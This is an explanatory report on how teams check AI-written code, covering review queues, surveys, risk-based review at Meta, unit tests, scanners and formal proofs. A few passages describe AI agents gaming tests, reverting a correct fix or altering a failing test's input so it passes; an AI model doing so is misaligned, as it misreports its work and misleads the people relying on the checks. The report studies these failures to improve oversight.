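These results help clarify the second half of the November finding, that "checking has not kept pace", in a way the surveys do not. The phrase could mean that finished code is waiting for approval, or that code is reaching users without a proper check. Code has grown much faster than releases, which fits the first meaning. If teams had simply stopped checking, releases should have risen more nearly in step with pull requests. But both could be happening. Each release may now contain far more code than before, and the people approving it may be reading less closely. The economists could not observe either, and they had no direct measure of software quality.

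Factors other than review could also hold releases back. A developer may write code for a project that never finds a purpose, or experiment with an agent and discard the result. App store data hint at this. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, so plenty of new software reached the public. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

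Public repositories leave out most of the private company software that the surveys concern. DX's data from inside companies points to a more modest change. The median engineer's output rose 37% over four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94 pull requests a week, and most groups of companies also deployed more often. The gains were largest at technology companies and at organizations with fewer than 100 engineers. DX did not compare adopters with similar non-adopters here, so other changes over the year could have contributed. Still, at least some of the extra code appears to reach users at the companies in its sample.

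### Surveys from companies that sell checking tools

Every survey in the first table comes from a company that profits if customers worry about their code, and this interest is evident in the reports. SmartBear titles one section "Autonomous testing is the answer", and Tricentis concludes that AI-driven development "requires AI-powered quality". Sonar says that developers who do not use its main product are 80% more likely to report that AI led to more outages. That claim compares 7% of non-users with 4% of users, and the two groups may differ in many ways besides the product.

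Tricentis, GitLab and Black Duck used outside polling firms (Censuswide, The Harris Poll and UserEvidence, respectively) rather than simply writing to their own mailing lists, which reduces bias in who was surveyed. But Black Duck's customers could still take part, and all three sponsors still had an interest in the questions and headlines.

Agreement among the six surveys is therefore weaker support than it first appears. Errors in independent surveys would tend to cancel out, but companies with the same interest can all err in the same direction. The surveys also agree less than their headlines suggest, because no two measured the same thing about checking. They asked about personal habits, company policies, untested code and workload.

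Several results deserve extra weight because they run against the sponsors' interests. In Sonar's survey, 58% said that AI had improved the quality of their team's code, and 36% said they had become more rigorous about code quality because of it. Tricentis found that 21% of organizations lacked confidence in delivering high-quality AI-generated code on deadline, compared with 33% for code written without AI. A company trying to frighten its customers would have had good reason to leave these results out, so they suggest that the answers are genuine and that the exaggeration comes mostly from the choice of questions and the headlines.

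The data from outside this group also have commercial ties. DX sells measurement, and Demirer and colleagues depended on data from Microsoft, which sells Copilot. But Microsoft would benefit from evidence that AI greatly increases finished software, and a 20% rise in releases is a disappointing result for a seller of coding tools. Together with the classifier study, these sources make the spread of AI-generated code about as certain as anything in this field.

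They also support the claim that the human stages of the work are under pressure, which is narrower than the claim that unchecked code is widespread. To establish the broader claim, a researcher would need to count the AI-written changes that reached users without a reviewer's approval or a passing test. Repositories record both events for every pull request, so a company could count these changes in its own code without asking anyone's opinion.

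## Human review of AI-written changes

When an agent opens its own pull request, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code, so she does some of the checks an author would normally do, as well as her own.

### How a reviewer works through a change

Suppose an AI agent opens a pull request for a web shop's discount rule, with six changed files, a tidy description and passing tests. The reviewer should begin with the ticket, because the agent wrote both the code and the description from its own reading of the task, and any misreading will appear in both. If the ticket is vague, she has to ask whoever requested the change.

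Discussing an AI-written change during review is often less useful than discussing a change with its human author. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about reviewing human-written and AI-written pull requests. If the logic was difficult, 71% said they would ask for clarification of a human-written change, compared with 50% for an AI-written one. One respondent said that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to".

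Next she reads the change, starting with the lines that determine who pays what and ending with renamed variables. She works through awkward cases by hand, such as an order of exactly €100 or a voucher that brings the total down to €99. Good naming and formatting in the code is little evidence that it works, since AI models produce both whether or not the logic is right. Of the respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looked correct but wasn't. About a fifth of all respondents check difficult AI-written logic by rewriting part of it themselves, compared with 11% who do so for human-written logic.

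The reviewer then has to trace the effects on other parts of the system, because the problem may be in code that the agent did not change. If a customer returns one item from a €105 order, the refund program has to account for whether she keeps her discount, and the agent may never have opened that program. Among survey respondents who found AI-written changes harder to review, 41% cited missing project context, the most common complaint.

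Finally, the reviewer decides whether the evidence is enough to approve the change. For human-written code, respondents' most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behavior (41%). For AI-written code, only 24% chose this reason, and 55% wanted to have reasoned through the critical cases themselves. If they could not verify one part in time, 44% would block an AI-written change until somebody resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

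Some evidence supports their caution about tests. The research organization METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people in charge of open-source projects, to review AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests of a well-known programming benchmark. The maintainers would not have merged many of the patches.

But reviewers may be less careful in practice than they say. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labeled "human" or "AI". The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds for whole pull requests, simplifying a change will help reviewers catch errors more than labeling it as AI-written.

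### How much reviewers understand

The *LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026* surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code.

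The two figures are compatible. Of those asked how well they understand such code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system. In terms of the steps above, most reviewers establish the intent and read at least some of the code, but few can reliably trace its effects.

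The 26% excludes everyone who was only fairly confident. CodeRabbit sells an alternative to manual review, so it benefits if human reviewers appear overwhelmed, though the 82% helps its case less. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), an earlier LeadDev survey of 500 engineering leaders, put human review of "every line" at 57%, which is lower than the 82% but reflects a stricter standard.

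Public records of agents' pull requests show much less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular repositories and found no recorded review on 61%. Only about 16% had a recorded review involving a person. In a sample of 230 merged requests from May and June 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44% had no human reviewer. Maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a record, so these figures overstate how often review was skipped. They also concern requests opened by agents, mostly in public projects, whereas in most companies a developer opens the request even if an AI tool wrote the code.

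### Larger changes and longer waits

In the LeadDev survey, 67% said that pull requests had become larger since their teams adopted AI tools, and half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

JetBrains' *The State of CI/CD in 2026*, published in October, provides similar evidence. CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery, the automated building, testing and releasing of software. Pogorelec (2026) summarizes the report in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*. She writes that teams using AI reported that the volume of generated changes slows reviews and makes reliability hard to assess, but she gives no percentage. JetBrains (2026) recruited respondents through an open invitation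 and a prize draw, so the sample was self-selected.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, used records from its customers' systems instead. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026*, with data analyzed as of March, covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over two years. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest use.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
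|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Files edited per pull request | +60% |
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Review comments per pull request | +25% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |

The last row counts requests that neither a person nor an AI tool reviewed. Its figure is a relative increase, so a team that used to merge 10% of its requests unreviewed would now merge about 13% that way.

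Comparing each team with itself removes differences between companies, but not differences between years. AI use mostly grew over the period, so high-use quarters were usually later ones, and the comparison also picks up the effects of layoffs, new deadlines and anything else that changed. *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026), from the training company Ardan Labs, similarly notes that the teams adopting AI fastest may also be under the most pressure to deliver.

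Faros' most quoted result, a 243% rise in production incidents per merged pull request, should be treated more cautiously than the review times. Faros interprets it as a more than threefold rise in the chance that a merge causes an incident. Ardan Labs objects that the ratio does not link incidents to particular changes. The result also seems inconsistent with Faros' other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 58% and merges per developer by 16%, which together would suggest an increase of about 36% per merge. The difference may arise because Faros averaged over different groups of teams, but the 243% figure is still not a usable estimate of the risk of one change.

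*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports, using the company's own repository data, that the lines of code in each human-submitted change grew by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, so code per developer roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76% of developers said they cannot verify AI-written code fast enough.

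### Why a nearly full queue is slow

Faros found a far larger increase in review times than in merged pull requests. A simple model of a queue shows how that can happen. If a team can review μ pull requests a week and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is

1 / (μ − λ) weeks.

For a team that can handle 50 a week, working five days:

| Arrivals per week | Capacity in use | Average time | Average number waiting or under review |
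|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 48 | 96% | 2.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 5 days | 49 |

Raising arrivals from 40 to 48 increases the work by a fifth and makes the average time five times as long. At 50 or more, the queue keeps growing.

The slowdown happens because changes arrive irregularly. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of work, and they cannot save the spare hours for the next busy week. With 20% of their capacity free, they soon clear a backlog, but with 4% free they are still working on it when the next backlog arrives.

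The formula treats the team as a single reviewer who takes requests in order. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), that every request gets reviewed, and that the arrival and review rates stay constant. Modeling the team as five reviewers who each handle ten requests a week changes the averages little, to about 0.8 days at 40 arrivals a week and 2.8 days at 48. The spread of review times matters more. If their standard deviation is twice the average instead of equal to it, the 2.5 days at 48 arrivals become about six. The queue takes about two weeks to reach its average at 40 arrivals but about a year at 48, so delays may still be growing for a team that has recently become busier.

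Larger pull requests also reduce the number a team can review. Suppose the team can handle 50 requests a week but receives only 24. Faros' increases would raise arrivals to about 28 and, if review time grows in proportion to size, cut capacity to about 33. Even if everyone worked as hard as before, the average time per request would rise from an hour and a half to nearly eight hours.

The least realistic assumption is that reviewers take as much time as a change needs, however long the queue. In practice they hurry, and CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that nobody can read everything line by line and still do the rest of the job, "so people skim". A short queue can therefore mean either that a team has enough reviewers or that it has stopped reviewing properly.

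### Ways to relieve the reviewers

Adding reviewers is the simplest remedy, and near full capacity even a small addition helps. If the team at 48 arrivals raises its capacity from 50 to 60, the average time falls from two and a half days to a little over three hours. But a new reviewer does not know the system well enough to trace effects through it, and experienced developers have other work. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or under three hours a week. If a review takes 48 minutes, covering 48 requests at that rate would need about 14 developers. Faros argues that extra reviewers treat a symptom, and that agents' code should have to pass tests and scans before a person sees it.

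**Limits on incoming changes.** A team might allow each developer two open pull requests at a time. If this cuts arrivals from 48 to 40, the average time falls to half a day. Some work then waits to be written instead of waiting for review, which does less harm because finished code goes out of date as colleagues change the files around it. The limit also matters less to users if the extra work was not reaching them anyway. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the build-automation company CircleCI, reports that activity on unmerged branches rose by 40% between the first quarter and August, while most teams delivered no faster.

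**Smaller pull requests.** Splitting every request in two does not reduce the amount of code to read. In the model, 96 half-sized requests against a capacity of 100 take 1.25 days each instead of 2.5. But if each half takes just 5% longer than half the original, capacity drops to about 95 and the queue grows without end. The better argument for small requests is review quality. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study of 77,949 merged pull requests, found that changes of more than 1,000 lines got a quarter of the attention per line that mid-sized ones did. Agents can follow a size limit in their instructions, but each part has to make sense on its own, or the reviewer will need to open all of them to understand one.

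### Sorting changes by risk

The remaining option is to review some changes more closely than others. Gill's rule is to sort changes by how they could fail and how much damage they would do, "regardless of who wrote the code". Changes to payments, permissions, database structure or the interfaces that other programs depend on go to an engineer who owns that area. Other changes get a lighter review. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, so a written rule would help even a team with no review queue.

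A team can start by assigning reviewers by file location, so that any edit in the payments folder automatically requires a particular reviewer. This rule is predictable and easy to apply, but it misses changes whose effects reach beyond their folder. The insecure discount calculation in the customer's browser, for example, would be in a folder of code for buttons and colors. Both authors and reviewers should therefore be able to raise a change's risk level.

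Statistical models can help sort AI-written changes for review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used simple measures of complexity to predict which pull requests would need a lot of review effort. Given one high-effort request and one other, its model ranked them correctly 96% of the time. But a change that takes little effort to review can still be risky. One wrong word in a permission rule may expose every account, whereas a long test file that takes an hour to read is unlikely to harm customers.

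Meta's model predicts harm more directly, by estimating how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues say that flagging 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, which makes the model a good basis for deciding which changes experts should review. But the unflagged 90% would still include 40% of the harmful changes, which matters if the team wants to stop reviewing that group.

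### Releasing low-risk changes without human review

Meta has taken this step for some changes. Its system, RADAR, first excludes code that is open source, subject to financial-reporting rules or in need of special review. The remaining changes need a low enough risk score and a favorable verdict from an AI reviewer. The reviewer accepts only categories such as formatting, extra logging and the removal of unused code, or functional changes that it rates as correct and low-risk. A recurring type of AI-written change also needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals. After approval, a delay gives people a chance to object. Meta also lets authors ship some human-written changes at once and have a colleague review the code afterwards.

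By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed its changes a third as often as others, and their incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. Adams and colleagues also report that median time to close fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

The low incident rate on its own does not show that human review was unnecessary. RADAR picks changes that seem harmless, so they should cause fewer incidents whether or not a person reads them. To measure what human review would have added, Meta would have had to randomly assign similar low-risk changes to human review or none, which it did not do. The best evidence comes from experts who examined the incidents and, according to a footnote, judged none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". If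 this means that a reviewer would not have caught them, skipping human review did little harm.

The case for skipping human review is strongest when a tired colleague would otherwise just click "approve". Exempting trivial changes gives reviewers more time for dangerous ones, though less than the number of exempted changes suggests, because trivial changes are quick to review. If the team at 48 arrivals released a quarter of its requests without human review, and those requests had taken up only a tenth of the reviewers' time, the average wait for the rest would fall from 2.5 days to about 0.9. CodeRabbit told Kerner that most of its own low-risk changes ship without human review, and that engineers who misjudge the risk can't skip review again until their record improves.

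One argument against letting low-risk changes skip human review is that colleagues learn how the system is changing by reading each other's work. Many harmless changes that nobody read can leave a team with a system it no longer understands. Sorting changes by risk can also fail, and pressure to deliver leads teams to exempt more of them. Meta relaxed its threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and saw no increase in harm, but it reports no statistical test of this.

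A small company also lacks Meta's ability to notice a mistake. If the web shop releases 300 changes without review and sees no incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 5% (0.99^300). Meta reaches 300 changes within minutes on a busy day, and it can release changes gradually and reverse them quickly. The shop would do better to start with a short list of changes that cannot affect prices, accounts or data, such as corrections to help pages, and have someone read a random sample afterwards.

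### Who answers for a change

The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable for how code behaves in production when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Among respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. The rest gave other answers, so many teams could end up arguing about accountability during an outage.

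In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of practitioners said unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, more practitioners wanted a statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the code (34%) than wanted a named maintainer (13%).

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular open-source repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

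It makes sense for the person who submits a change to answer for it, since she chose to use the agent and can decline to submit code she can't explain. If the approver took all the blame, nobody would volunteer to review, and developers could pass along unread code without consequence. But an approver with no responsibility has little reason to read closely. A team can hold the submitter responsible for the code and the approver responsible for doing the review its risk level requires. If no person approves a change, whoever allowed that category of change to skip review should answer for that decision.

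### What failing review looks like

Fast approval of large changes is the easiest warning sign to measure. Size matters because one minute is enough to review a spelling correction. Among nearly 78,000 merged requests, Reviewsaur found 509 approvals that came sooner than anyone could have read the diff. That number is small, but the count misses reviewers who wait an hour and then approve a change they haven't read.

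Approval without comment is a more ambiguous sign, because the reviewer may have discussed the change in person or found nothing to correct. In the same study, 62% of approvals had no written comment, and within the same repositories that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022. Reviewers had formally requested changes on only one in 23 merged requests. Reviewsaur also sells a tool that quizzes reviewers about each change, so it benefits if people believe that reviewers don't read the code. A team learns more from tracking its own reviews over time, especially if comments become rarer while changes grow. Comments from AI tools need to be counted separately, because they can make a request that nobody read look thoroughly discussed.

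Waiting times help distinguish a shortage of reviewers from a lack of care. Since September 2026, GitHub's usage metrics API has given companies the median and 90th-percentile times from readiness to first review, from first to final review, and from final review to merge (*Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages*, 2026). Long waits before the first review suggest too few reviewers, while very short times between the first and final review of large changes suggest skimming. The figures cover only merged pull requests, so they omit those still in the queue.

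None of these numbers measures whether reviewers understand the changes they approve, but a team can test that by asking them. A manager might pick ten recent approvals at random and ask each reviewer what the change does, what else it affects and why the evidence was good enough to approve it. The reviewer may look at the code again, but not ask the agent. If the change adds a discount, for example, the reviewer should be able to say what happens when a customer returns part of an order. Even if reviewers poorly understood a quarter of all approved changes, there would be about a 6% chance (0.75^10) that all ten answers were good, so the team would need to repeat the exercise, drawing most of the sample from its riskiest changes.

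## Automated tests, security scans and proofs

Reviewers have little time, so a team should use automated checks to find as many faults as possible before a colleague reviews the change. In TestMu AI's survey, 41% of teams run such checks on AI-written code before merging it. Different kinds of checks find very different faults.

### Compilers and type checks

The quickest checks, which take only seconds or minutes, usually run first. They include the compiler and the type checker, which rejects code that mixes up kinds of data, such as by adding a customer's name to a price. In the web shop, these checks would stop a change that calls a pricing function that doesn't exist, or that calls the function without specifying the currency.

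Neither would catch that the discount code uses "greater than" where the ticket has "or more". Both comparisons take two numbers and return yes or no, so both are valid code. Developers can make type checks more useful by giving euros and cents separate types, so the checker rejects comparing a total of 10,000 cents with a threshold of 100 euros, though this takes extra work at the start. In some languages, a developer or agent can also switch off the type check for a value, and a reviewer should ask why whenever a change does this.

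### Unit tests and the €100 order

A unit test compares the code's result for a chosen input with an expected value. Suppose an agent writes the discount rule like this, leaving gift cards aside:

```
if total > 100:
    price = total * 0.9
else:
    price = total
```

The shop wants 10% off orders of €100 or more, so the first line should use `>=`. When the developer asks for tests, the agent can work out the expected values from what the code does or from what the ticket requires.

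| Order | Price the code gives | Test from the code expects | Test from the rule expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| €99.99 | €99.99 | €99.99 (pass) | €99.99 (pass) |
| €100.00 | €100.00 | €100.00 (pass) | €90.00 (fail) |
| €100.01 | €90.01 | €90.01 (pass) | €90.01 (pass) |

The two sets of tests try the same orders and run every line of the code, so they have the same code coverage (the share of lines that the tests run). A team that requires only a minimum level of coverage would accept either set.

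Tests written from the code can still catch accidental changes in behavior. But if a colleague corrects the symbol next year, the €100 test will fail, and an agent told to make all tests pass may change the symbol back.

A test's expected values should come from the ticket or from the person who requested the change, preferably before the code exists. The ticket can include a few examples, such as "an order of €100 costs €90". A team can also have a second agent write the tests from the ticket without seeing the code. Both agents may misread a vague ticket in the same way, so a person should at least read the expected values, which is much quicker than reading the tests.

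Clear, complete requirements matter at least as much as a good test writer. mabl's *The 2026 State of Quality Engineering Report* (2026) covers a survey of 996 developers, quality specialists and technology decision-makers in the United States and Britain. When asked why bugs reach production, 42% cited incomplete or missing requirements, and nearly a quarter cited AI hallucinations or misunderstood context.

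The choice of inputs matters too. If a tool tries 1,000 random orders between €50 and €150, the chance that one of them is exactly €100.00 is about 10%. Random testing needs about three million tries for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in a million. Most large projects limit the computing time they spend on tests, and Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* warns that these projects miss rare cases until customers find them. The company proposes using the program's structure to choose tests, so that finding a fault ten times as rare would take a fixed amount of extra computing time, instead of ten times as much.

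Another approach, property-based testing, starts from a property, a statement that should hold for every input, and a tool then generates inputs that might break it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers such properties itself. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python libraries for working with data. The researchers checked the findings extensively by hand, which is necessary because an agent can infer a property that is wrong. In the shop example, it might reasonably infer that adding an item never makes an order cheaper. Under the shop's real rule, a customer with €99 of goods who adds a €1 pen pays €90 instead of €99, so the tool would report a bug in correct code.

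Unit tests typically run in a fraction of a second each, and agents can write them very cheaply, but somebody has to keep them up to date. In the mabl survey, 41% named test maintenance as their biggest testing problem, and respondents spent about a fifth of their week checking AI-generated tests and code by hand. mabl sells test automation, so it benefits from both results. It also warns that an AI tool may repair a broken test so that it passes but no longer checks what its author intended. In the shop, an agent could make the failing €100 test pass by changing the order to €110.

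### Integration tests and staging

Integration tests catch faults that appear when parts that work alone are used together, such as the shop's checkout and its invoice program. To run them, the team needs the systems those parts rely on, such as a database and a payment service, or simple stand-ins.

Stand-ins are fast, but they reflect the developer's beliefs about the real service. If she thinks the payment service expects euros when it expects cents, her stand-in will accept euros too and the test will pass. As in the €100 mistake, the code and the test share a wrong assumption.

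A staging system is more realistic but slower. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes an October report by LocalStack, which sells isolated cloud environments for testing. In LocalStack's survey, 65% of respondents said their teams generate at least twice as much code as before adopting AI, and 32% said at least five times as much. For 42%, staging takes more than ten minutes to incorporate each code update. Developers who share a staging system often take turns so that their updates don't conflict, and most say downtime interrupts them at least once a week.

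At ten minutes per update, a team that takes turns can make at most 48 updates in an eight-hour day, even if the tests take no time. An agent that needs six attempts to fix one fault uses an hour of that day. In the survey, 79% of respondents said their teams give agents cloud access for development, testing or staging. Respondents also estimated that nearly 40% of AI-generated code never reaches production. A team can therefore save a lot of staging time by staging only changes that have passed the faster tests and that somebody still wants.

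Realistic staging also misses faults. In the LocalStack survey, 97% of respondents reported production failures that staging cannot reliably catch, such as network problems, different resource limits, mismatched settings and faulty access rules. This is good evidence that these gaps exist, but it doesn't show how often they matter. In addition, 54% said they encounter more bugs in AI-generated code, which may partly reflect the larger amount of code. Pogorelec gives no sample size for any of these results.

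### Static analysis

Static analysis scans code without running it, so it doesn't need a working system, and many teams do it alongside the unit tests. The simplest scanners look for known bad patterns, such as an outdated encryption function. Better ones trace how data moves through the program. If text from the shop's search box can reach a database command uncleaned, the scanner reports that an attacker could type in their own command. It can find this flaw even on a path through the code that no test has tried.

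A scanner cannot find the €100 mistake, because the code looks wrong only to someone who knows the rule. The main drawback of scanners is false alarms. Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 places in the shop's code, ten of which contain a flaw. If it finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 58 warnings, of which 50 are false. At ten minutes per warning, the team spends nearly ten hours to find eight flaws.

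That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for serious flaws, but developers who mostly see false alarms soon stop reading the warnings. It is usually better to block merges for only a few reliable kinds of warning, and only when the change itself introduced them, than to turn on every rule at once.

### Dependency checks

A program may contain far more code from outside libraries than of its own. A dependency check lists these libraries, including those that other libraries depend on, and looks up each version in public databases of known flaws. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) recommends such a check for AI-generated code, along with a filter that blocks malicious packages before developers install them. Veracode sells both. The filter is especially useful with AI tools because a model sometimes recommends a library that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish harmful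 code under the invented name.

The lookup takes little time or effort, but it misses flaws that nobody has reported. It also flags flaws in parts of a library that the program never uses, which Aitel and Geer would count as hazards rather than risks. Most of the work comes afterwards, when the team upgrades a library and has to repeat its tests in case the new version behaves differently.

### Security scans of a running system

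Some security tools attack a running copy of the software. A web scanner might fill in every form on the shop's site with hostile text. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and detects crashes. These tools find faults in settings and in how parts of a system work together, which static analysis often misses. A full scan can take hours and may fill a database with junk, so teams tend to run it overnight on a staging copy.

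These tools need a sign that something has gone wrong, such as a crash, but many faults produce none. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company's researchers tried four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

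The insecure version of the shop's discount, in which the customer's browser calculates the price, is a logic bug of this kind. A scanner could change the price to €1, and the shop would return an ordinary order confirmation. The scanner would miss the flaw because it has no correct price to compare against. To catch it, the team has to write a test that sends a false price and checks that the shop refuses it.

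### How often AI models write insecure code

Veracode has measured how often models write insecure code when nobody mentions security. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) adds 11 models to a series that now covers more than 100. Veracode says each new model attempted 80 coding tasks, and that the series spans four programming languages and four categories of vulnerability. In the previous edition, each task offered a choice between a secure and an insecure way to write the code, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

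*AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which a model passes a task if it avoids introducing a vulnerability from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious security risks in web applications. The average pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in the first of four rounds of testing.

Results varied widely by language and type of flaw. Models passed 63% of the Python tasks and 30% of the Java tasks, although Java was the only language with a clear upward trend. They passed 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). In this kind of attack, someone might post a product review containing hidden code that runs in other customers' browsers. If the four types of flaw counted equally, the average pass rate for the other three would be about 70%, so the overall pass rate depends heavily on Veracode's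 choice of tasks.

Veracode also reports that models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. The headline average of 56% must cover a different set of models, because these two groups combined cannot average more than 52%. Model size made little difference, but models that reason before answering did somewhat better than others (56% against 51%).

The best of the 11 new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks, while six scored between 50% and 53%. The results came out in July, so they don't include the newest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also don't cover agents that scan their own work, because Veracode tested the models without tools, safeguards or human review. Such an agent could do much better. If a scan caught four-fifths of the flawed solutions and the agent fixed all of those, the failure rate would fall from 44% to about 9%.

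Veracode's test doesn't support Constantin's claim that AI still ships "a security hole in nearly half" of its code. Veracode chose tasks in which a security mistake was possible, which isn't the case for much ordinary code. If such a mistake were possible in one in ten of the shop's changes, a 44% failure rate on those would put a flaw in about 4% of all changes. The published results also include no score for human developers on the same tasks, so they don't show whether AI-generated code is less secure than the code it replaces. They are better evidence that a team should ask for secure code explicitly and scan what it gets.

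### Proving that code meets a rule

Tests try some inputs, but formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that code has a stated property for every input the proof covers.

For the discount, let t be the order total in whole cents. The rule sets the price R(t) as follows, where ⌊t/10⌋ is a tenth of the total, rounded down to a whole cent:

- R(t) = t, if t < 10,000
- R(t) = t − ⌊t/10⌋, if t ≥ 10,000

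Suppose the agent's code calculates a price C(t) in the same way, except that it gives the discount only if t > 10,000. Proving the code correct requires showing that C(t) = R(t) for every possible total. Both give t below 10,000 and t − ⌊t/10⌋ above it. At exactly 10,000, the code gives 10,000 and the rule gives 9,000, so the proof fails. Once the developer changes > to ≥, the proof succeeds and covers every order the shop could receive.

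Real proofs are far longer, and people write them in special languages such as Rocq or Lean so that a program called a proof checker can verify each step. Writing them used to take a huge amount of work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took experts years.

AI models have made proofs much easier to produce. Their tendency to make things up matters less here than elsewhere because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still need to read the statement being proved, but not the proof, however long it is.

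### The Anthropic–Theorem project

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published machine-checkable proofs, written by Anthropic's model Claude, about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the method as turning tests into proofs. The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes generated data to the library.

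EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs establish that the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq checked them, and the project took a few weeks.

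The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One bug made libexpat, a library for reading structured text files, write past the end of a block of memory when given certain inputs. These bugs may be the most persuasive result for a team deciding whether to try formal verification, because finding them is useful even if the team never relies on the finished proofs.

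The guarantee covers 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, so a function that none of them reaches could still crash. It also assumes that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors and do many things at once. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the fixed version, so users who haven't installed the fix don't benefit. EconoTimes also mentions targets that Claude could not prove.

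Other projects are reducing some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most servers. Such proofs are about the compiled program that the computer runs, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs.

### What a proof leaves open

Above all, the stated property may not be the one that matters. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and the shop's faulty discount code never crashes. If someone had copied the property "orders above €100 get 10% off" from the code, the code would satisfy it for every order, but a customer who spends exactly €100 would still pay too much. Properties should therefore come from the same source as the expected values in tests.

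AI models often get the statement wrong when they write it themselves. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite research in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, an agent got 89.5% of its Lean statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

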